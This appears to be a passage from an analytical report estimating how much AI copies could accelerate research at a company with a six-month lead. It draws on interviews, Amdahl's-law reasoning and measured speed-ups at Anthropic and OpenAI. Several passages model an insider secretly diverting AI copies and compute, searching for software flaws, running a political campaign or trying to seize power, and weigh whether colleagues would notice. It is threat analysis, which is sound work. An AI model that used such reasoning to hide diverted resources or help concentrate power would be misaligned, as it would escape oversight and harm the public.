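Opinions differed on how much better the experiments could become. One person thought that choosing experiments almost perfectly "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do." Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so AI copies with good judgment could run more of the valuable ones. Small tests should gain the most, because their code often takes longer to write than to run. Large runs have less to gain, since researchers usually fix the bugs at small scale first.

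Some improvements need little computing power. One researcher mentioned better prompts, better software around a model, and fine-tuning, which is a short extra round of training for a particular purpose. These would suit a company with many copies of a model but few spare chips. Another researcher suggested having the copies work on hard problems and training the next model on their best answers, which would turn labor into training data.

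The interviewees also disagreed on whether the acceleration would last. Researcher 4 expected it to fall from 10 to about 3 over a longer stretch of progress, and researcher 5 expected it to rise. One interviewee thought the easy improvements would run out without more computers. Another expected a new approach, comparable to the architecture behind today's language models, which fast researchers would find sooner. For a six-month lead, the short-term estimates of 1.5, 3 and 10 are the most relevant.

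With the running example's λ of 0.5, the imagined workforce's labor counts as 30 × 30^0.5 = 164 times the human staff's. Multipliers of 2 to 20 then imply a σ between about 0.5 and 1.2, a narrower range than Whitfill and Wu's data allow. But these are five opinions from early 2024, before AI agents did much research work. Forethought found the interviewees through its contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. Researcher 3's separate gains from fewer bugs, better design, smaller tests and better use of resources also multiply to at least 400, far above their overall estimate of 20. Presumably the gains overlap or something else limits the total.

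### Does faster research speed itself up?

The running example assumes that the copies do not improve during the six months. If better AI sped up research enough to produce still larger improvements, this assumption would make the lead look too small. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs, such as human staff and training compute. It occurs if

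return to research × research gain per unit of AI capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1.

They estimate the first term by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the term is about 1. For the last term, past data on training compute suggest that a 2.7-fold increase in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point has to make research about 15 percent more productive.

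Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. They spread this gain over the 16 points and get 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). The gain would have needed to be about ninefold to reach the threshold. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

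That conclusion depends on uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues also list Anson Ho's estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent. The same rough calculation would then show a self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, given how quickly OpenAI has increased its use of AI for coding. If it grew sixfold a year while algorithmic efficiency still grew threefold, the threshold would be 25 percent.

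An acceleration can also stop soon after it starts. Suppose training a model requires two equally expensive processes, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Even if that process becomes free, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, probably beginning with work that is easy to check, such as making models run faster. Whitfill and Wu show that a shortage of experiments has a similar effect. If σ is below 1 and experiment compute is fixed, research effort has a ceiling, so the acceleration cannot sustain itself unless ideas become easier to find as research advances.

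Much of the information needed to settle these questions exists only inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues list what they would like the companies to publish, along with what outsiders already know.

| Quantity | What outsiders know | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from 3-fold to 10-fold a year | Training compute of models since 2024 |
| Research staff | Total staff grows 2-fold to 3-fold a year | How many of them do research |
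| Experiment compute | About 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 | What the experiments are, and how spending on them changes |
| Computing for AI workers | Almost nothing | Spending on it over time |
| How easily labor replaces experiments (σ) | Inconclusive estimates | Trials that vary labor and computing at random |

A company could measure σ by randomly giving some teams extra researchers and others extra chips. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI workers instead of extra people. This would also allow large increases in labor, which matters because doubling a team's labor has nearly the same effect across different values of σ. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. Their answers would be opinions, but informed by the experience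 of allocating chips every week.

### An insider's share of the computers

The need for experiments limits an insider much more than it limits the company. An insider who diverts 1 percent of the copies in the running example gets 8.4 times the research pace of the human staff, as long as the work is pure thinking. If the insider also has only 1 percent of the experiment compute, C is 0.01 and L is 8.4. The pace then falls to 0.29 times that of the human staff at σ = 1, and to 0.08 times at σ = 0.8. Over six months, the secret project would make about as much progress as the human staff make in two months at σ = 1, or in two weeks at σ = 0.8. To build a better model in secret, the insider would have to take a large share of the company's chips, which colleagues waiting for their own experiments would probably notice.

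The shortage of experiment compute offers little protection against work that needs few experiments. It would hardly slow an insider who wants the copies to search software for flaws or plan a political campaign.

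## Discount for waiting on the physical and social world

If σ is 0.8, a middling value, the copies in the running example make AI research go 5.1 times as fast, but they would not speed up every other kind of work that much. A proof is finished once someone has thought of it and checked it, while a drug has to be tested in patients, who take as long to recover as before. The multiplier for a six-month lead therefore depends on the kind of work, and anyone who quotes one should say which kind they mean.

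The waiting share, f, is the share of a project's original duration spent waiting for the outside world, which faster thinking does not shorten. If M is the multiplier for the rest of the work, Amdahl's law gives

progress multiplier = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ M)

Suppose a project used to take two years, one of thinking and one of waiting. With M = 5.1, the thinking shrinks to ten weeks, but the waiting still takes a year, so the whole project takes 14 months and is only 1.7 times as fast.

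### What intelligence cannot speed up

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines millions of fast copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. The main limit he sees on their progress is the speed of the outside world. Cells, animals, machines and people respond at their own pace, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

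He adds four other limits. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a vastly better forecaster could predict them only slightly further ahead. Human constraints include people's habits, the behavior of governments and laws on clinical trials. Finally, physical laws limit, for example, how many transistors fit on a chip.

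The waiting share f covers only some of these limits. Slow cells and slow regulators cause waiting, and so does missing data if someone can build an instrument to collect it. But chaos and physical law can make a task impossible however long the company waits, so no value of f describes them. Amodei expects AI to eventually find ways around many of the other limits, such as by developing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. Developing those methods takes time, though, so a company with a six-month lead has to rely mostly on existing ones.

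Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, or about ten times the normal pace. He reasons that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that many of these discoveries could have come much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. In such cases, most of the delay was in having the idea. Amodei is still very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments and equipment need several rounds of trial and error and each round takes a minimum time. Even his tenfold speedup requires a waiting share of 0.1 or less.

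### Mathematics and computer security

Mathematicians need no laboratory, so they wait mainly for someone to check the answer. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by a model it had not released (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt (The Indian Express, *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*). If the failures took no longer than the successes, 4,000 agents could have attempted every problem in one afternoon.

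Checking the results is taking much longer. About 42 percent of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure on November 29. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. It also corrected fourteen others. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious, and worries most about those without a Lean proof.

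A Lean proof does not establish whether a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out, so people still have to judge both. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant and found only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

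The Lean code may also prove something different from the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen found such a mismatch in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution. OpenAI also has a 1,147-page proof for Yang–Mills, another famous problem, which it is keeping private while a committee of five physicists decides whether to believe it.

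The waiting share in mathematics depends on who has to be convinced. It is close to zero for a company that will act on any proof that a computer has verified. But major results typically need months or years of expert review before mathematicians accept them, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Good writing can shorten the review. When Claude improved a bound concerning the Riemann zeta function, two mathematicians at Anthropic wrote a concise version of the proof for experts, and two outside specialists examined it on short notice.

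People looking for security flaws get quick answers because they can try an attack on their own copy of a program and see at once whether it works. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens to find cryptographic weaknesses with Claude Mythos Preview. Defenders wait longer because a patch protects only the computers whose owners install it. Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry attack still spread around the world through computers that lacked it. A company that uses its lead for defense may find thousands of flaws in the first week and then need months to get other people to fix them.

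### Laboratories, factories and voters

Amodei writes that biology experiments can take days or weeks on cells, months on animals, and often years on people. Regulators add further delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) mention in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the American drug regulator has to announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. Its meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results were announced. The COVID vaccines still won approval in nine months, which was exceptionally fast, but Amodei thinks two months might have been possible.

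People also have to do the laboratory work, and AI advice may not be enough to make them good at it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

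The AI still helped somewhat. People who had it got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. They also needed fewer attempts at that task. Since the AI cannot have made the cells grow faster, this suggests that it helped people avoid mistakes. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement in success on a typical task, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

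This is weak evidence about a company with a large lead. The participants were novices who might not notice a wrong answer, the models were from mid-2025, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success. Trained biologists with current models could gain far more. But the contrast with computer work is probably real. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, also finds that AI seems to help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

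Physical weapons need both tests and factories. The Manhattan Project took about three years, from August 1942 to August 1945, and much of that went into building plants to make fissile material. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the lead time for new power plants and high-tech factories at one to three years, excluding permits. Their fastest example is Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took ten months. A company could therefore finish a design during a six-month lead but still have no product when the lead ends, unless an existing factory could make it.

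A political campaign can show people two versions of a message and compare their reactions the same day. But it learns whether it has won only on election day, and AI cannot make election day come sooner. US House elections take place every two years, so a six-month lead that begins at a random time has a one-in-four chance of including one. Campaigners without an election to win also have to wait, because people take time to change their minds and talk to one another.

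The table shows how many waits of each kind would fit one after another into six months if the thinking between them took no time.

| What the work waits for | Time | Number in six months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for a mathematical result | About 3 hours | 1,460 | The Indian Express |
| Expert review of a major mathematical result | Months or years | Few or none | International Business Times |
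| Experiment on cells | Days to weeks | 26, at a week each | Amodei |
| Experiment on animals | Months or more | 2, at three months each | Amodei |
| Approval of a vaccine, at COVID speed | 9 months | None | Amodei |
| New power plant or high-tech factory | 10 months to 3 years | None | MacAskill and Moorhouse |

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such delays will not prevent AI from producing a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, while they estimate that the research effort AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year. Once AI matches human research effort, total effort will grow at close to AI's rate. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop getting bigger and AI effort grows only fivefold a year, which still compounds to a 10-million-fold increase over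 a decade.

They then calculate that research effort has to rise about 600-fold over the decade to produce a century of progress, if λ = 0.75 and ideas get harder to find at the historical rate. A 10-million-fold increase would produce more than 300 years of progress.

This calculation treats research as pure thinking, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments, equipment and human trials will slow it down. They argue that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so fast progress in mathematics and computer science can make up for slow progress in medicine. They also expect AI to get much more out of each experiment, since it would be worth devoting millions of years of labor to designing the best ones. AI researchers would also have advantages such as expertise in many fields at once. To allow for physical delays, they round the required increase up to 1,000-fold and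 multiply by ten, which gives 10,000-fold, still far below 10 million.

The apparently generous safety margin depends on MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, which gives physical inputs a weight of 0.3 and assumes that thinking can always replace them (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1). If σ were 0.5 instead, unlimited thinking would raise research effort only 3.3 times (1 ÷ 0.3) until someone built more laboratories. They expect a rush of investment in equipment and robots. That is a reasonable answer over a decade, but few new laboratories would open within six months.

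In a footnote that credits Phil Trammell with the point, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider research that has to wait for experiments in sequence. They replace the usual formula with one in which the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Multiplying effort by 10 million then makes progress 13 times as fast, and they concede that "the case no longer seems clear," especially since this version ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The case may be weaker than they suggest, because effort reaches 10 million times its old level only at the end of the decade. Under the same formula, the average pace over the ten years is about seven times normal. That gives about 70 years of progress, which is still extraordinary but less than a century.

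Their argument is weakest for a short lead. In another footnote, they allow for a fixed lag of a few years before more research effort leads to technological progress, and say this would delay the century of progress without canceling it. Such a delay hardly matters to a forecast for a whole decade, but a lag of even one year would be twice as long as the lead in the running example. The average across fields is also the wrong measure for a company or an insider with a particular aim, such as developing a vaccine, which a century of progress in mathematics would not provide.

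### Shortening the wait

If a project needs k tests in a row and each takes time t, it cannot finish in less than k × t. Shortening the tests can speed up the project more than any amount of extra thinking. With a waiting share of 0.5 and M = 5.1, halving the wait raises the multiplier from 1.7 to 2.9, while infinitely fast thinking raises it only to 2. A company with a lead should therefore assign many of its AI copies to making the tests faster.

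Simulation replaces a slow test with a fast one. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to match what it did in one year. Experiments still reveal some details, important for drugs, that AlphaFold does not predict. AlphaFold also learned from decades of laboratory measurements, and many other fields lack such data.

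AI agents have begun to build simulations too. In *Morpheus.AI* (2026), agents built and refined models of living tissue without human help, and another AI program scored the models against criteria taken from published studies. A high score means that a model reproduces known experimental results, but only new experiments can show whether its other predictions are correct.

Automated laboratories shorten the gaps between tests. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, includes a demonstration in a real laboratory, where an OpenAI model wrote a protocol for a robot and used it to carry out a working procedure. If a technician would have left finished samples on the bench over the weekend, a robot that never stops saves two days, but it does not shorten the week the cells take to grow.

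Better-chosen tests reduce k. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes an AI system that proposes a hypothesis, picks an experiment to test it and revises the hypothesis afterwards. This lets it find underlying laws with fewer experiments, though so far it has done so only in simulators. The approach also requires a model that learns from each result, and the evidence that models do this is mixed. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) cites one study in which several models mostly ignored earlier results and another in which capable models benefited from them. In its own test, every model did worse when it was shown which genes it had already tried but not the results, so the models were evidently using the results. A program trained specifically for the task used them better.

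Clinical trials could become smaller if drugs worked better, because the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Amodei thinks much of the slowness of today's trials comes from evaluating drugs that barely work. AI can also reduce the number of patients needed by predicting each participant's outcome. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses such predictions to remove some of the random variation, without biasing the result if the predictions are poor. If, for illustration, the predictions explained a fifth of the variation, the trial would need about a fifth fewer people. Recruitment would take less time, but a treatment meant to prevent a relapse within a year would still take a year to test.

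Parallel trials leave k × t unchanged but produce more answers in that time. A company that tests 100 compounds side by side learns about all of them in the time it would take to test one, which is a large gain if it can list good candidates in advance. Amodei expects parallel work to provide much of the acceleration. But testing 100 compounds at once requires 100 times as many samples or patients, so a company could hardly keep it secret.

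### The running example

The multiplier of 5.1 comes from AI research, where the scarce equipment is computers. The example also uses it for other fields, on the assumption that their instruments and laboratories are about as scarce. Mathematics needs hardly any equipment, so the earlier figure of 84 is a better starting point there.

| Waiting share | Multiplier, starting from 5.1 | Progress-years in six months | Multiplier, starting from 84 |
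|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 84 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The waiting shares are illustrative. A share of 0.1 might suit software that people have to try out before its makers can improve it, and a share of 0.9 might suit a drug whose trials take up most of its development. As the share rises, the uncertainties in the earlier steps matter less. Without any waiting, the two starting points differ 16-fold, but at a share of 0.5 they give speedups of 1.7 and 2.0. Someone who knows that half of a project is waiting can therefore estimate its speedup fairly well without knowing how many copies the company runs or how good they are.

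All these multipliers are averages over whole projects, so they can mislead when a single test is long. Suppose the company uses its lead for the two-year project described earlier, and the year of waiting is one clinical trial at the end. The copies finish the thinking in ten weeks and the trial begins, but it still has more than eight months to run when the lead ends. In the table, the lead counts as 0.8 progress-years, but the company does not yet know whether its drug works. Only a trial of less than 16 weeks would have finished in time, and no number of copies could complete a trial longer than six months during the lead.

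The company could start with a trial already under way, or act on its design without waiting for the result. A careful drug company would wait, but an insider trying to seize power might accept a high risk of failure, so long trials hinder reckless people less than the table suggests.

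## Check the estimate against measured speed-ups

The multiplier of 5.1 for AI research comes from assumed inputs, so anyone relying on it should compare it with what companies have observed. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on one platform in August 2026, as many as the company in the running example. If those agents were as fast and as good as the imaginary copies, Anthropic's research would now be several times as fast as before. Published measurements of how much AI helps range from 52-fold to about 1.2-fold, mostly because some cover a single task and others a whole company.

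### Single tasks

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

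The figure of 52 measures how fast the finished code runs, so it does not show how much sooner the work got done. Anthropic warns that the figure depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved and should not be read as a speedup of real training. It is more useful for comparing models.

In another experiment, Claude agents proposed and ran their own tests of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how far they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of work and $18,000 of computing. Two people work about 80 hours in a normal week, so the agents used about ten times the labor. However, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and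 people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

### Shares of the work

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. Anthropic's staff do much more than write code, so this does not mean the company works five times as fast. Suppose coding takes 30 percent of a researcher's time, an invented figure. If Claude does 80 percent of the coding and takes none of the researcher's time, the researcher saves 24 percent of the day and works about 1.3 times as fast.

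A broader measure is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's research work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from level 0, where AI has no part in the work, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude reached that level for 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

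If that 26 percent took no human time and everything else stayed the same, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger, since Claude also collaborates on most of the remaining work, or smaller, since supervision takes time. The rating is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make it. The company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

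### People and teams

The typical Anthropic engineer added 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Anthropic also polled 130 research staff in March, and their median estimate was that they could produce about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI.

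Such answers have since risen much faster than any measure of results. In October, staff reported a 12-fold gain, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. It also cited its own research showing that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

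OpenAI asked a better question when it surveyed 101 of its research staff about what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40 percent of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. If 60 percent of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply each person's labor by 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67. The computing answer implies a smaller gain. Losing 30 percent of its computing power should reduce a team's output by at most 30 percent, so agents that only make up for that loss make the team at most 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as productive. Both multipliers still rest on opinions, and people may be reluctant to give up their colleagues, but both are far below 4 or 12.

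In a study of 802 developers outside the AI companies, He and colleagues (July 2026) reported 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. Counting pull requests is better than counting lines of code because each one is work that somebody thought worth submitting, but the count ignores how large or useful the changes are.

### Finished products

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. If coding went 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, a 1.3-fold increase in releases would mean that coding had been only about 36 percent of the work of releasing a product. The rest would include deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved.

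The number of releases also doesn't measure quality. A developer might use the extra code to make each release better instead of releasing more often, although better software should eventually attract more users.

### Whole laboratories

The best measurement of a whole company's speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, including test scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took about two and a half full-time staff and fifteen interviews.

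METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, in which case AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

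The result depends on METR's choices. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its rivals do. Infobae adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The index also favors tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve most.

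Outsiders cannot examine most of this evidence because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani also report some disagreement within METR's team. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that he shares many of METR's conclusions but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research.

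Anthropic's estimates had been slightly lower. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card still put the speedup at 1.5 or more, and that a later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Someone looking only at released models could still argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting acceleration.

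The difference between "less than two" and "about two" is within the margin of error, but it can affect what a company tells the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of an Anthropic report from August. The public one stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private one gave a central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

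OpenAI's figures show a smaller gain. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now work 5.7 eight-hour days for every day a researcher works, up from 0.5. Since August 2025, OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's version of the index, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 for the industry since late 2024. The ratio is 1.17, so an 11-fold increase in agents' work came with progress about a sixth faster than the industry's trend.

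The two companies' results are hard to compare because they cover different periods and use different tests. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more coding and other work by agents, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics. If AI is improving fastest at coding, the same company would seem to be accelerating more on Anthropic's index than on Epoch's.

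In September, Ramez Naam argued that OpenAI's chart of success on real research tasks was flat. The company's November figures no longer support that, because success on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. But more successful tasks don't necessarily mean faster research, and TechRadar makes the same point about OpenAI's other activity figures.

### Why the gain shrinks

| What improved | Gain | What the figure leaves out | Measured by |
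|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a small training program | 52-fold | Time saved, and gains on real training | Anthropic |
| Code added per engineer per day | 8-fold | Quality and usefulness | Anthropic |
| Pull requests | 2.09-fold | Size and value of each change | He and colleagues |
| Software releases | 1.3-fold | Quality of each release | Demirer and colleagues |
| Progress of Anthropic's models | About 2-fold, 1.8-fold from AI | Work that is hard to test | METR |
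| Progress of OpenAI's models, against the industry's trend | 1.17-fold | How much is due to AI | OpenAI |

The gain is largest for single tasks partly because of how people choose them. Anthropic's test suits a model that can rewrite code, time it and try again hundreds of times, because the test has a clear goal and an automatic score. Much research has neither. Even when AI does one kind of work much faster, the project still has to wait for the other work, as in Amdahl's law.

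People also use cheap labor on less valuable work. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic presents it as work that would not have happened otherwise, so the company evidently did not think it worth four years of an engineer's time. Counting it as four years of saved labor would overstate how much it sped up development of the next model.

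Anthropic's company-wide gain is larger than the gain in software releases, even though a company is a bigger unit than a product. The measurements cover different people with different tools, so they do not show how a single gain changes from smaller units to larger ones. Anthropic's staff use models that nobody else has, and its researchers can often try out an improvement without waiting for customers to accept it.

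### Will the small gains last?

The gains may be small because heavy use of agents is new. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, agents at OpenAI have worked more hours than the human researchers only since June. A new model takes months to develop, so the models METR tested in October draw on a lot of research done when agents were fewer and less capable. If this delay is the main reason the gains are small, progress should keep accelerating for a while even if companies stop adding agents.

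Some bottlenecks are also easy to remove. At Anthropic, people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so the company now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change. In a test on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of Anthropic's website. At OpenAI, agents now do so much of the debugging that one team reportedly closed its help sessions. But removing one bottleneck exposes another. Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

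Computing power may be a longer-lasting limit. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher who runs them reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had more computing power by then. More agents might not have produced the same increase without more chips. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles disappear.

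Judgment is a second candidate. OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though one specialist in pretraining, the longest stage of training, said that an agent had suggested important ones. To test judgment, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and had models propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the proposal above the human's choice 51 percent of the time when it came from the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent when it came from Mythos Preview. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' proposals higher only about 20 percent of the time. A model like this is useful to someone who is stuck, but a company that always followed its advice would abandon many good decisions.

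Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas. Most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never learns to choose good projects, people who spend all their time choosing projects can direct many more of them. This is a reasonable argument for further acceleration, but the extra projects would still need enough chips to run.

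METR saw no evidence of an obstacle that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this, because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of them. The next year of data should be more informative. If agents' work keeps growing several-fold while models improve no faster than they do now, the most likely explanation will be a lasting limit.

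### The running example

METR's figure measures progress in models, and models also improve because companies train them with more computing. Suppose, for illustration, that half of past progress came from larger training runs and half from research. A research multiplier of 5.1 would then make models improve

0.5 + 0.5 × 5.1 = 3.05 times as fast.

That is slightly above 2.8, the upper end of METR's confidence interval. The multiplier of 9.2 that the formula gives for σ = 1 would make models improve 5.1 times as fast, which METR could hardly have missed. METR's estimate that AI makes progress 1.8 times as fast implies a research multiplier of (1.8 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 2.6 if research accounts for half of progress, or 1.8 if it accounts for all of it.

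So if Anthropic's 30,000 agents are typical, at least one input to the running example is too high. The table changes one input at a time and gives "research labor" as a multiple of the human staff's labor, after allowing for duplication.

| Change to the example | Research labor | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 5.1 |
| Three times as many human researchers | 49 | 4.4 |
| Quality factor of 0.01 instead of 0.1 | 27 | 3.7 |
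| A tenth of the steps wait for people | 9 | 2.6 |
| Copies finish work at human speed | 8.4 | 2.5 |
| σ of 0.5 instead of 0.8 | 84 | 2.0 |

A larger staff would not explain the difference, and neither would lower quality alone. Any of the last three changes brings the multiplier to between 1.8 and 2.6. The interviews best support waiting for people as the explanation, since Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mostly as an assistant and that it makes few contributions entirely on its own. Lower speed is also plausible, because GPT-5 needed many tokens for an hour's work.

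OpenAI's survey suggests that the combined values for speed and quality in the running example are too high. In that example, eight hours of a copy's work are worth a full human day. If 5.7 agent-days raise a researcher's labor 1.67-fold, as in the survey, they add 0.67 of a human day, so each agent-day is worth 0.12 human days. Allowing for duplication with λ = 0.5, each is worth 0.31 human days.

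A low σ would fit Anthropic's result just as well, but it would limit how much a better model could help. If agents are slow or have to wait for people, a better model can raise the multiplier a lot. If σ is 0.5, no model, however good, can raise the multiplier above 2 until the company gets more experiments out of its chips.

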